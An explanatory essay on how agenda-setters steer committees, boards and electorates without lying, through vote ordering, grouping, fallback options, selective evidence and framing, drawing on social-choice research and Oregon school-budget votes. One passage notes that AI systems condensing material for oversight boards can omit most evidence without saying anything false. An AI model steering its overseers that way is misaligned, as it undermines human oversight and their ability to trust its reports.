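# Agenda-setting and control of information as influence on oversight committees and boards

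## How a group can be steered without being lied to

Agenda-setting is the power to decide which questions a group votes on, in what order, and what happens if it votes no. Control of information is the power to decide which facts reach the group's members, and in what form. Political scientists and economists have studied agenda-setting since the mid-twentieth century, mostly in legislatures, and some of their central results are theorems. Both powers matter a good deal when the group's job is to oversee someone else, because the party being overseen often writes the group's papers and drafts its motions.

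An oversight body is a group with formal authority to approve, question or stop what another party does. Examples include legislative committees, utility commissions, panels of scientists who advise a drug regulator, and company boards.

### Why oversight goes to groups

Some governments give the job to one person. *Utility Regulators* (Smith, 1997), a World Bank note for countries setting up new regulators, compares a single regulator with a commission of three to five members. Smith judged the single regulator faster, cheaper, more predictable and easier to hold to account, but thought a commission could better resist improper influence, was less subject to one person's preoccupations and could reflect a wider range of views. A commission's members can also serve staggered terms, which weakens its tie to any one government.

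Company law makes a similar choice. Bainbridge, in *Why a Board?*, observed that corporations run mostly on authority but are headed by a body that works mainly by consensus. He defended this arrangement by citing experiments in which groups often made better decisions than individuals. Bergman and Fredén (2022), however, argue in *Collegiality and efficiency in bureaucracy* that a regulator under one head does better than one run by a group when the regulated firms all want the same thing. They tentatively suggest that the firms find a regulator with a single head harder to win over, which is roughly the reverse of Smith's judgement.

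A group needs a procedure, which a single official can do without. Someone has to draw up the agenda, decide the order of the motions and send out the papers. Part-time bodies depend on this help the most. Alces (2011) wrote in *Beyond the Board of Directors* that typical directors of the largest multinationals spend about seventeen hours a month governing the company and get much of what they know about it secondhand.

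### Four levers

Someone who wants a particular decision can steer the group without lying, by influencing which questions it considers, how its votes are ordered and grouped, what evidence it sees, and how the options are described.

Before a group votes, someone chooses the questions. In *Agenda Formation* (1993), a passage of which opens *An Intellectual Odyssey*, the political scientist William Riker described a "misty swamp" of things people talk about as possible subjects for decision. Politicians draw from it the much smaller set of issues that a group will consider, and whatever they leave out stays as it is. Even a vote on one proposal involves a second option, the fallback (political scientists call it the reversion point), which takes effect if the group rejects the proposal. A poor proposal can look attractive if the fallback is much worse. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller,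 2015) points out that doing nothing is almost always a possible outcome, even though nobody proposes it, and that it can mean keeping the present policy or reverting to a level of tax or spending fixed in advance.

The agenda setter decides which options a group votes on, in what order, and how they are grouped. As Barberà and Gerber (2017) remark, people have known since ancient times that the order of business can change a group's choice even when its members' preferences stay the same. Grouping can also change the choice, as in this example adapted from Miller, in which a council of three considers building a library and a swimming pool. One member wants both. Another wants only the library and the third wants only the pool, and each of these two would rather have neither than both. If the council votes on the library and the pool separately, each passes two to one, but if it votes on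 them as a package, the package fails two to one.

Whoever controls the evidence decides which facts reach which members, when and in what form. A critical report can go to the chair on Monday and to everyone else as they sit down to meet on Friday. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still cover only the three studies that point one way, mentioning in an appendix that others exist.

Description, or framing, means putting the same options in different words, for instance as gains or as losses. Riker coined the term "heresthetic" for the art of arranging a choice so that one's own side wins. *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (Policy & Politics, 2018) applies heresthetic to policy-makers trying to pass an unpopular measure, who recast it to connect with attitudes people already hold but had not thought relevant.

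This matters for AI because the people who oversee AI systems often work as a board, committee or agency, and AI systems increasingly prepare what these groups read. When a model condenses two hundred pages into two, it leaves out most of the evidence before any member reads anything, and it can do this without including anything false.

### One committee, three possible winners

The power of ordering is easiest to see in a small case. Ito, Khan and Lund sit on a committee that must award one grant to one of three projects. Each member has a clear ranking of the projects.

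| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ito | A | B | C |
| Khan | B | C | A |
| Lund | C | A | B |

Ito and Lund prefer A to B, Ito and Khan prefer B to C, and Khan and Lund prefer C to A. The majority preference therefore runs in a circle, which is called a majority cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century, and these rankings are the standard example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* and elsewhere.

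A chair, who has no vote, sets the order. The committee votes on two projects, and the winner then meets the third. Suppose the members vote sincerely, backing the project they prefer at each step without planning for later votes. If the chair opens with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If the chair opens with A against C, C wins and then loses to B. If the chair opens with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. The project that enters last wins each time, so a chair who favours any one of the three can get it chosen by holding it back until the second vote. The chair does this without telling anyone anything untrue, and a two-to-one majority of sincere votes decides each step.

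The minutes will not show the steering either. Three projects make three pairs, but the committee votes on only two. When A wins, the missing vote is A against C, which A would have lost. Miller makes the general point that votes taken this way can never reveal that a cycle exists.

The outcome can be worse if there is also a project D that all three members rank directly below C. Suppose the chair first puts C against B, and B wins. The chair then puts B against A, and A wins. The last vote is A against D, and D wins the grant because Khan and Lund both prefer it to A. The committee has funded D even though every member prefers C, which it rejected in the first vote.

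Curello and Sinander (2020) proved in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* that a chair who knows nothing about the members' preferences can do as well as one who knows exactly how each vote would go. Their result applies to committees that have to rank all the options, such as a hiring committee deciding who gets the offer first and who gets it if that candidate declines. One method is to start with a vote between the two options the chair likes least, then match the winner against the next least liked, and so on up to the chair's favourite. The chair then repeats the procedure for second place and each place below it. If the chair ranks the projects A, B, C, the committee would put B over C and then A over B. Since a ranking has to be consistent, this places A above C without a vote, against the wishes of Khan and Lund. The proof assumes that each pairing would come out the same whatever came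 before it, as it would with sincere voters.

Without a cycle, setting the order of votes no longer determines the winner. If Lund ranked the projects C, B, A instead, project B would beat both of the others. An option that beats every other option in one-to-one majority votes is called a Condorcet winner, so it wins in any order if members vote sincerely on two options at a time.

So a lot depends on how common cycles are. If each of three members were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three options, 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle, about one in eighteen. Real voters' preferences are less random than that. According to the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago, virtually all real-world elections have a Condorcet winner, and in partisan contests voters' preferences largely line up from left to right. This is less reassuring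 for a board weighing cost, safety and timing at once, because its members' preferences may not line up along a single dimension.

### When members look ahead

Members can also recognize what the chair is doing and vote strategically, considering at each step what later votes will produce. Suppose the chair has announced a vote between B and C, with the winner to face A. Khan likes B best but can work out that B would lose to A, Khan's last choice, whereas C would beat A. Khan therefore votes for C, as Lund does anyway, and C gets the grant. When members vote strategically, the winner is the project that beats the one held back for the final vote.

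| Project held back to the last vote | Winner if members vote sincerely | Winner if members vote strategically |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | C |
| B | B | A |
| C | C | B |

The chair can still obtain any of the three results, but only by judging correctly which sort of voter is in the room.

A real example comes from the US Congress in the 1950s. A bill offered federal aid to schools, and Representative Powell moved an amendment denying the money to states with segregated schools. In Miller's simplified account, Northern Democrats preferred the amended bill, then the plain bill, then no bill. Southern Democrats preferred the plain bill, then no bill, then the amended bill. Republicans most wanted no bill. The amendment passed but the amended bill failed, leaving no bill, although a majority preferred the plain bill to that outcome. Northern Democrats could have saved the plain bill by voting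 against an amendment they agreed with. Miller suspects that Republicans may have liked the amended bill least and voted for the amendment so that no bill would pass. In that case, the plain bill was a Condorcet winner and strategic voting defeated it.

Tyszler and Schram (2015), in *Information and strategic voting*, ran laboratory elections among groups of twelve whose preferences typically formed this same cycle. They found that people voted strategically, abandoning their favourite, more often when their second choice was worth more to them. Each election had a single round, won by the option with the most votes, so the finding does not show whether people will think through a sequence of votes to its end. Curello and Sinander take non-strategic voting to be the norm in Congress.

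For some time, theorists regarded voters' ability to look ahead as at least a partial safeguard against the agenda setter. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that, in a rich enough space of policies, a setter could lead sincere voters, who don't look ahead, to any outcome. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that strategic voters, who do, hold the setter to a narrower range. Both results assume that the setter fixes the list of proposals beforehand. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the setter choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. Given enough rounds and a known last one, the setter then gets his or her favorite outcome even from strategic voters, provided that for every other outcome there is some alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer to it.

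The grant committee meets that condition if the setter ranks the projects A, B, C. If C is the fallback and there are two rounds, the setter first proposes B. The members reason that if B passes, the setter will propose A next, and A will beat B. If B fails, C still stands, and the setter will propose B again, because B would beat C and A would lose to it. The first vote therefore decides between A and B, and Ito and Lund prefer A. So Lund votes for B, the project Lund likes least, because rejecting it now would lead to its winning in the second round. The setter gets A, whereas the same strategic members would have chosen C under the fixed order.

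The setter's power depends on the deadline. Ali and colleagues cite models in which the group can always reopen the question, which makes the setter much weaker. They conclude that a setter with no natural deadline gains by inventing an excuse for one.

### Influence on a person and influence on a group

Most accounts of manipulation describe one person influencing another's mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do X instead of Y and could nag, sulk, play on a fear or make her doubt her own judgement. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) defines manipulation as a way of getting a person to do something they were "not initially inclined to do".

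The grant committee is hard to fit into that picture. In the sincere version, Ito, Khan and Lund each did what they were inclined to do. Their beliefs and wishes did not change during the meeting, yet the order of business determined where the money went. A person whose preferences ran in a circle would be confused, and an adviser might exploit that confusion, but a group's preferences can run in a circle even when every member is perfectly consistent. An investigator who questioned the members one by one would therefore find nothing wrong with any of them.

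Evidence and framing come closer to what Irving does, because they work through what people believe and notice. But they act on the facts and words the whole group shares, and need not involve pressure on anyone. If Khan receives a true memo about costs and Lund a true memo about benefits, neither memo is misleading on its own. The choice of who gets which memo steers the group, and only someone with both memos and the distribution list could see it. Rules against deceptive messages or the bullying of individuals, written with Irving and Tonya in mind, cover little of this.

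## The flying club vote: how the order and grouping of votes change the result

Michael Levine, a lawyer, and Charles Plott, an economist, belonged to a flying club of about 65 members that had to choose a fleet of aircraft. Plott and Levine (1978) recalled in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that early discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about the remaining fleets, and the club would meet once to decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They described the episode in a 1977 article, *Agenda Influence and Its Implications*.

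The club could not vote on a few hundred possible fleets one by one, so someone had to break the choice into questions. Members voted first on how many planes to have, then on how many of them should be secondary planes, of a different type from the main fleet, and then on what type the secondary planes should be. Until the last question, they were choosing between groups of fleets, and the order of the questions determined who would vote together. Because size came first, everyone who wanted a seventh plane was on the same side, including members who would have disagreed about what it should be. Asking about the number of secondary planes before their type likewise put everyone who wanted two of them on the same side.

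The club voted 14 to 6 for seven planes. Thirteen members then voted for two secondary planes, and the vote on their type tied 10 to 10. The chairman tried to put other motions, but the meeting rejected them and kept to the agenda. According to Levine and Plott, the Condorcet winner was a different fleet from the one the club chose, and members never had a chance to choose it under the agenda.

The vote on type was tied, so one member more or fewer at the meeting would have decided it, and the agenda alone cannot explain how it came out. Only twenty members voted on that question, less than a third of the club. The club also met only once, under one agenda, so the meeting does not show what the same people would have done under a different one.

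### How a favourite can lose without a cycle

A smaller, invented club shows how an agenda like this can defeat a Condorcet winner. Three pilots must choose between six planes, six plus a fast one, and six plus a roomy one.

| Pilot | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mora | Six planes | Seven, with the fast one | Seven, with the roomy one |
| Nagy | Seven, with the fast one | Six planes | Seven, with the roomy one |
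| Okoro | Seven, with the roomy one | Six planes | Seven, with the fast one |

Six planes would beat either of the other fleets two to one. But if the club votes first on the size of the fleet, Nagy and Okoro carry the vote for seven planes, because each has a favourite fleet with seven. The club then chooses the fast plane over the roomy one, with votes from Mora and Nagy.

Now suppose the pilots first vote on which plane they would add if the fleet grew. The fast plane wins again, but this time the vote on size is between six planes and seven, including the fast one. Okoro, who likes that seven-plane fleet least, votes for six, and six wins.

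The order of two reasonable questions changed the result, even though these rankings contain no cycle like the grant committee's. Six planes beats both alternatives, and the fast plane beats the roomy one. The order matters because, under the first agenda, Okoro has to choose between six and seven planes before anyone knows whether the seventh would be the fast one or the roomy one.

Okoro could have prevented this by looking ahead, seeing that a vote for seven would end in the fast plane, and voting for six. More generally, if all members know one another's preferences and vote strategically, any series of two-way majority votes will select a Condorcet winner if there is one. The Condorcet winner would win the last vote in which it appeared, so at each earlier step a majority would choose the side that led to it. An agenda like the flying club's therefore works only if enough members do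 not look ahead, or do not know enough about the others' preferences to do it well.

### Repeating the vote in a laboratory

Plott and Levine next tried the method on groups whose preferences they could control. They ran four agendas, keeping the members' payoffs for each option the same under all of them. Three agendas produced the predicted winner. Under the fourth, the participants held a straw vote, and the prediction failed. Plott and Levine concluded that no one could dismiss the club's decision as accidental.

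Four groups are a small sample, though it would take some luck to predict three results correctly. The failed prediction suggests that a chair who wanted to protect an agenda like the flying club's would have good reason to discourage straw votes. A straw vote tells members where the others stand, which is what Okoro needed to know.

The predictions also depended on how people choose between groups of options, which is less obvious than how they choose between two planes. Plott and Levine assumed that a member might vote for the group containing their favourite, against the group containing their least favourite, or for the group with the higher average value, and they treated which of these a given member would do as a matter of chance. An agenda setter has to consider these habits because they can change the result. Each of the three pilots has a seven-plane fleet as their least favourite,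 so if all three voted against the group containing it, the club would unanimously choose six planes at the first vote.

### Whether voters learn to look ahead

Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, had groups take a fixed sequence of two-way votes. People voted sincerely at first, but strategic voting became more common with experience. Keeping members' preferences the same from one meeting to the next encouraged strategic voting more than announcing how many voters held each set of preferences.

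This is a little surprising after the straw vote. It suggests that information about the other voters isn't always enough, and that people learn how an agenda affects them partly by losing under it. A standing committee that votes on similar matters every month could learn that way. The flying club met only once to buy planes, so its members couldn't, and neither can a panel that an agency convenes for a single decision.

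Herzberg and Wilson (1988), in *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting*, began with the common assumption that legislators and school board members vote strategically. They found little evidence for it outside theory, and their own laboratory results conflicted with the claim that such voting is everywhere.

### Trading votes with the chair

Committees also vote on lists of unrelated items, any number of which can pass. A council might vote on a bridge, a road and a dam, each in a different district. If the members are selfish and look ahead, the chair gains nothing by choosing which item comes first. Fischbacher and Schudy tested whether this is also true of people who return favours in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*.

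Each committee had three members and voted on three proposals. Each proposal gave a different member six points and took two points from each of the other two. So a majority had reason to oppose each proposal, but everyone would gain two points if all three passed. Members could not talk or make binding deals, so a member who wanted support could only vote for someone else's proposal and hope for a vote in return.

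Selfish members would reject every proposal. Whoever has already won six points has no selfish reason to help pass the last proposal, so it fails. Members who foresee this have no reason to vote for an earlier proposal in exchange for later support. If members do return favours, an early place on the list becomes valuable, because members whose proposals come later will vote for yours in the hope of getting votes in return. If they don't get them, you keep your six points and each of them is two points down.

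The data came from 225 students in Konstanz, Germany, who voted through twelve rounds in changing groups. A chair chose the order of the proposals for 120 of them, and a computer chose it at random for the rest. Members traded votes, early proposals did better, and most chairs chose an order that suited themselves. Members who benefited from the chosen order voted for the chair's proposal more often, and those who lost out did so less often, but not by enough to make the chairs stop ordering proposals in their own favor.

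The chairs showed some of their restraint later, by repaying support more often than ordinary members did. The committees also passed more proposals than under a random order. Such bargains are not always harmful, since passing all three proposals left everyone better off in this game.

Fischbacher and Schudy also varied whether the ballot was secret. The chair gained more from setting the order when votes were open. Members could see whose support to return, and the chair could see who had withheld support. Members punished chairs mostly when the ballot was secret.

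### Why looking ahead is not enough

People often fail to vote strategically, though they improve. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, questioned how much it would help if they always did. Theorists who saw strategic voting as a safeguard had assumed an amendment agenda like the grant committee's, in which the winner of each vote meets the next option. Ordeshook and Schwartz pointed out that many real agendas, notably in Congress, have a different form. When they allowed every type of agenda that common parliamentary practice permits, the setter's influence grew, even over strategic voters.

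One alternative is a successive agenda, in which the group votes yes or no on each option in turn and stops at the first one it accepts. The grant committee shows the difference. Bring back project D, which every member ranks directly below C:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ito | A | B | C | D |
| Khan | B | C | D | A |
| Lund | C | D | A | B |

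Suppose the chair asks for a yes or no on D, then on A, then on B, with C getting the grant if all three fail. The members reason backwards. A majority prefers B to C, so B would pass if it came to a vote. A vote on A is therefore a choice between A and B, and Ito and Lund would vote for A. This means that rejecting D leads to A. Khan and Lund both prefer D to A, so they vote yes on D, and it gets the grant. All three members would rather have funded C, even though none of them made a mistake.

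Strategic voters could not end up with D under an amendment agenda. C beats D and also beats A, the only project that D can beat, so theorists say that C "covers" D. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) credits Jeffrey Banks with showing in 1985 that strategic voters under amendment agendas always choose an option that nothing covers. The known limit for successive agendas is looser, requiring only that the winner belong to the top cycle, a set of options linked by a circle of majority preferences. All four projects belong to it here.

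So a chair who can choose the form of the agenda as well as the order has more influence over the result. The difference between the two forms is easy to miss in a meeting, because "shall we approve this one?" sounds no more loaded than "which of these two do you prefer?"

### How far a setter can lead a group

The grant committee had at most four options, but a group choosing amounts, such as how to split a budget, has practically unlimited options. McKelvey's theorem about leading sincere voters to any outcome, proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), covers choices like these, where the options vary along two or more dimensions.

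In a simple example, three members are dividing $100,000, starting from an almost equal split. Each cares only about their own share, and the agenda setter wants nearly all the money to go to the third member.

| Proposal | First member | Second member | Third member | Who gains and votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $33,000 | $33,000 | $34,000 | |
| Vote 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | First and second |
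| Vote 2 | $51,000 | $0 | $49,000 | First and third |
| Vote 3 | $0 | $1,000 | $99,000 | Second and third |

Each proposal passes two to one and leaves its majority better off than before. After three votes, two of the members have lost almost everything. The third member wins in the end, but only by losing everything in the first vote.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that a series of votes connects almost any two points under two mild conditions. Members' preferences must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a policy never causes a jump in how much someone likes it, and no two members' preferences may match exactly over any small region. The end point can even be one that every member likes less than some other available option, like project D.

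Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, explains why the number of dimensions matters. If a legislature is setting a single tax rate, and each member prefers rates closer to their ideal, the middle member's ideal rate beats all others. With several dimensions, members can form a majority to change whatever is in place by each giving way on what matters less to them. Under the same assumption about preferences, a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a majority vote, then almost never exists. Where one does, an arbitrarily small change in preferences can remove it.

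In experiments, committsees' decisions tend to cluster, at least when every member can make proposals, although people sometimes read the theorem as a prediction that they will wander widely. *Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey, 2014) reviews many such experiments, starting with Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott's 1978 study of 65 five-member committees. The members chose a point on a blackboard and were paid according to the group's choice. Anyone could propose a new point at any time, and the meeting went on until a majority voted to stop. When a Condorcet winner existed, the results clustered near it, although few landed on it exactly. When the experimenters moved one member's ideal point slightly, so that no Condorcet winner existed, the results still clustered in much the same way.

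There are some theoretical reasons for this. Feld, Grofman and Miller found that voting of this kind pulls strongly towards the centre, so a setter can move a group towards the middle much more easily than away from it. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton studied agendas that arise from the participants' choices, instead of taking the agenda as given, and obtained sharp predictions where the older theorems seemed to imply chaos. McKelvey's theorem is best understood as describing what one person with sole control of the agenda could do. A group whose members can all propose motions is much harder to lead to an extreme.

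### Riker, Mackie and how often this happens

William Riker thought this kind of manipulation occurred throughout politics. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that voting cannot reveal a popular will because the result depends so much on procedure and strategy. In a line Ingham quotes, he wrote that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

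Riker changed his view of cycles over time, according to his critic Gerry Mackie, a political theorist (*New dimensions*, in *Democracy Defended*, 2003). Mackie reports that in 1958 Riker believed cycles were common but hard to detect. Riker later conceded that they seldom arise by themselves, but maintained that politicians create them on the issues that matter most by introducing new alternatives or new dimensions of dispute.

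Mackie replied that Riker had to show manipulation to be frequent, harmful and impossible to remedy. He reviewed Riker's historical cases, including the claim that a contrived voting cycle lay behind the biggest event in American history, and judged them all mistaken. *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009) adds that cycles are absent or trivial among mass voters and that no one has demonstrated them in real legislatures. It concludes that agenda control is therefore "of limited importance", and that equal access to the agenda could deal with any agenda control that remained.

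The evidence mostly supports Mackie's view of large electorates. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) analysed many sets of real rankings and found an outright Condorcet winner in 86 per cent of them. The share was about 96 per cent where the people or events doing the ranking largely agreed, but only 37 per cent in rankings of cities. The collection also includes sports such as the Tour de France, so it would be rash to apply its figures to company boards.

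Mackie's argument is harder to apply to small bodies. He relies on a result that strategic voters choose one of the uncovered options, and that these options shrink to a small central area as the number of voters with varied views rises above about nine. Many boards and commissions have fewer members than that. Mackie also cites an analysis in which the uncovered options included 93 per cent of the results of earlier committee experiments. Palfrey notes that in many of the experiments without a Condorcet winner, the uncovered options made up a large share of the sensible outcomes, which makes the prediction rather vague.

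Ingham thinks that Mackie "greatly overstates" his case, and that part of it rests on confusing two meanings of "cycle". The word can mean that a group keeps reversing its decisions over time, or that a majority would prefer something else whatever the group decides. Mackie cites the stable, central results of experiments as evidence against the theorems, but stable decisions rule out only the first kind of cycle. The experimenters had deliberately given people preferences with no Condorcet winner, and people still had those preferences when the voting stopped. *Can Populism Be Defended*, a review of the dispute, finds Mackie's attack on the empirical claims powerful but his argument for why Riker might be wrong in theory less convincing.

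This argument only partly applies to the flying club. Mackie infers from the rarity of cycles that agenda control doesn't matter much, but the club had a Condorcet winner and chose something else, so there was no cycle at the top of its preferences to exploit. Even if Mackie is right about all of Riker's cases, a setter can still steer a group by dividing one decision into several questions, provided that enough members answer each one sincerely. One anecdote and a few laboratory groups can't establish how often that happens, but the evidence on cycles doesn't show that it is rare, and voters in the laboratory did begin by voting sincerely.

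### When the order makes no difference

An agenda setter has no power over a group that always has a Condorcet winner and whose members always vote strategically. But *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) proves that an outside interest that can push its policy through such a group even once will gain from doing so in the long run.

In the model, a committee chooses a policy repeatedly and learns from experience. After trying a policy, members revise their opinion of that policy only. Suppose that, left alone, the committee would choose policy Q in the first year and policy P in the second and third. A lobby that wants P has enough influence to force it through in the first year. The lobby might worry that this will backfire, because members will learn about P before they have tried Q.

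If the order of votes never matters, the lobby need not worry. Without interference, the committee would have chosen Q at the start, so Q was the Condorcet winner and beat every other untried policy. Trying P has not changed anyone's opinion of those policies, so the committee must choose Q or P in the second year. If it chooses P, the lobby has already had its policy twice. If it chooses Q, it has now tried each policy once, as it would have without interference, and it chooses P in the third year. Either way the lobby gets P at least twice, as it would have anyway, and may get it three times.

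Without a guaranteed Condorcet winner, the lobby's early success could lead members to adopt a third policy after a year of P, and then another, so that P is in force for one year instead of two. Anesi and Yu extend the argument to cases where nobody can predict what the committee will learn, and conclude that no committee of this type is safe from both agenda setters and outside interests.

The result has three limits. Anesi and Yu count how often a policy is in force, but they don't consider what the lobbying costs or whether the lobby has the access to do it. Their condition is also demanding, since a Condorcet winner must exist after every possible run of experience. Finally, the trade-off holds in only one direction, so a lobby may still be able to profitably capture a committee that a chair can manipulate.

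## Oregon school budgets: the power of a take-it-or-leave-it proposal

The flying club's agenda influenced the outcome through the order and grouping of several questions. In the 1970s, an Oregon school district usually asked voters only whether they approved its proposed budget. The district's influence came from what would happen if they rejected it, which sometimes meant having no school.

Each district could raise some property tax without a vote. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) simplified the rule to a figure based on what the district had spent in 1916, increased by 6 per cent for every year since. To spend more, the district needed voters' approval every year. Districts that had spent freely in 1916 therefore had a large allowance sixty years later, while many others had none. As late as 1989, 100 of the state's 303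 districts had no permanent allowance and had to ask voters for money every year (Education Week, 1989).

In such a district, a "no" vote could close the schools. Voters in Estacada rejected a $2.9 million tax increase in November 1981 by 1,784 votes to 1,635, after four similar defeats in the previous year. The superintendent closed the schools that Friday, according to Education Week (1981), and 2,500 students had to arrange their own enrolment elsewhere. In 1987, The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* counted nine such closures since 1976. Closures were rare partly because districts could hold another vote. State law allowed up to eight votes a year, according to *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982).

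### Why a worse fallback helps the proposer

Romer and Rosenthal treated the district as a monopolist that alone could put a budget on the ballot and wanted the largest one that would pass. Wanting a larger budget doesn't require bad faith, since a superintendent may sincerely believe that the community needs more schooling than it wants to pay for.

Suppose that each voter has an ideal budget and judges any other amount by how far it is from that ideal, whether above or below. Line the voters up by their ideals and call the middle one the median voter, with ideal budget *m*. The fallback, *q*, is below *m*. If the proposal fails, the median voter ends up *m* − *q* short of the ideal, so he or she will put up with a budget that is too large by the same amount. The largest acceptable budget is

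*m* + (*m* − *q*) = 2*m* − *q*.

Voters who want more than the median voter also prefer this budget to the fallback. It therefore passes, provided that someone who is exactly indifferent votes yes. With *m* = 100, the results are:

| Fallback | Shortfall if the budget fails | Largest budget that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 40 | 60 | 160 |
| 90 | 10 | 110 |

Each dollar cut from the fallback budget raises the budget the district can get passed by a dollar. With a fallback of zero, the district gets 200, twice what the median voter wants, and that voter is no happier than if the schools had closed. The district does this without misleading the voters. They would choose 100 over 200, but 100 is not on the ballot. The district's power disappears once the fallback reaches 100, because a majority will then reject anything larger.

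The exact formula depends on voters disliking overspending and underspending equally. Romer and Rosenthal proved, without that assumption, that a lower fallback never reduces the budget that passes. They assumed only that each voter likes a budget more as it approaches his or her ideal from either side.

Counterintuitively, most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because this raises the fallback budget. Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to zero-base budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would require officials to justify each programme's whole budget from zero. They warned that it could increase spending on programmes that most legislators wanted to keep, since losing a programme altogether is a stronger threat than another year at the old budget.

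The fallback can be something other than a sum of money. In another example, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the more money they will approve. In the model, law or history fixes the fallback. But an official who could worsen it, for instance by neglecting the old bridge, would have a reason to.

### Testing the model in Oregon

Oregon was a good place for a test because a district's fallback budget depended on conditions in 1916 rather than on what its current voters wanted. If voters got the budget they preferred, similar districts with different fallbacks would spend about the same.

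*Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) summarises the early Oregon research. Districts with fallback budgets low enough to threaten closure spent an estimated 15 per cent more per student than districts whose fallback budgets were just high enough to avoid it. Districts that held no vote spent over 99 per cent of what the law allowed them to spend without one.

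The 15 per cent figure is the effect of a closure threat, not the whole difference between a very low fallback and a high one. It also comes from comparing different districts. The researchers controlled for influences such as household income and the local cost of taxes, but districts that spent little in 1916 could have differed in other lasting ways.

Between 1980 and 1983, abrupt rule changes allowed some districts to put two budget proposals to voters at once. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014), in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, used these elections to test the predictions that the second proposal would meet more opposition than the first and that districts free to choose would make only one proposal. The second prediction follows from the model because, if a district with a fallback of zero offered 100 as well as 200, the median voter could refuse the 200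 without closing the schools.

A change in the fallback provided a more direct test. In May 1987 Oregon voters approved a "safety net" that let a district whose budget failed keep taxing at the previous year's level. Ten years earlier, 69 per cent of voters had rejected a measure that would have limited districts to two votes a year and allowed roughly the previous year's levy if both failed, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 1, Elections for School District Levies Amendment (May 1977)*.

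*The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compared budgets before the change with those under the safety net, from 1987 to 1990. It found that the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening something worse. This is better evidence than the earlier comparisons because the fallback changed while the districts stayed the same, although other things in Oregon could have changed too.

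A high fallback protects voters from excessive proposals, but it also makes reasonable ones easier to reject. By late September 1987, 37 of the state's 304 districts were operating under the safety net, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Some critics called the amendment a "safety noose". Voters in Hillsboro rejected a $2.5 million levy, and the district cut fifty teachers and all sports. La Grande lost its band, choir and school transport for rural students.

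### Do proposers push as far as they can?

The model assumes that the district wants as much money as possible. Romer and colleagues tested this assumption in 544 New York school districts outside the cities in 1975–76. If voters there rejected the main budget, schools could stay open on a "contingency" budget, though they might have to drop activities such as sports between schools. A district that aims for the largest budget that can pass should win or lose narrowly, whereas one that proposes what the median voter wants should usually win comfortably.

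| Students in the district | Districts | Average "yes" share, first vote | Lost the first vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3,000 | 362 | 63.9% | 75 |
| 3,000 to 6,000 | 111 | 55.0% | 34 |
| Over 6,000 | 71 | 49.9% | 33 |

Large districts look much more like budget maximisers, but their electorates are probably also more varied, and varied voters produce closer results whatever the district's aim. Romer and colleagues concluded that this greater variety was the main effect of size, but not the only one. A district with 10,000 students spent an estimated 9.6 per cent more per student than an otherwise similar one with 1,000.

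After a defeat, second votes averaged about 50 per cent in favour in districts of every size. This is what one would expect if most of the districts that lost had already been asking for as much as they could get. A district that had honestly misjudged its voters might instead be expected to come back with a widely acceptable proposal.

More recent research covers bonds, through which districts borrow to build and repair schools. If voters reject a bond, they keep the buildings they have. Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025), in *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, collected 7,511 bond votes from eight states between 1995 and 2017 and fitted a model in which the district sets the agenda. They estimate that voters prefer more classroom space, while districts prefer upgrades such as athletic facilities, so the two can disagree about what to buy as well as how much to spend.

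In 2000, Californians lowered the majority needed to pass a school bond from two-thirds to 55 per cent. Grosz and Milton (2022), in *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding*, compared school and college districts with other local governments before and after the change. Districts asked for 59 per cent more per resident, and the amount that voters approved more than doubled. But the median "yes" share fell only from about 70 to 64 per cent, so many districts still won by more than they needed to and did not ask for as much as the new threshold allowed.

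Some of this extra money may have helped students. Biasi and colleagues simulated a California that had kept the two-thirds rule, and found that student achievement would have grown 19 per cent less. Milyo (2025), commenting on their work, noted that the lower threshold came with other changes, including audits, limits on the tax and restrictions on when districts could hold the vote. He also suspected that many voters rely on endorsements and on their trust in local government, and pay little attention to what a bond would buy.

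### A setter who can propose again after each vote

The basic model ends after one vote. Some setters, like the grant committee's in the first section, can choose each new proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) calls this real-time agenda control.

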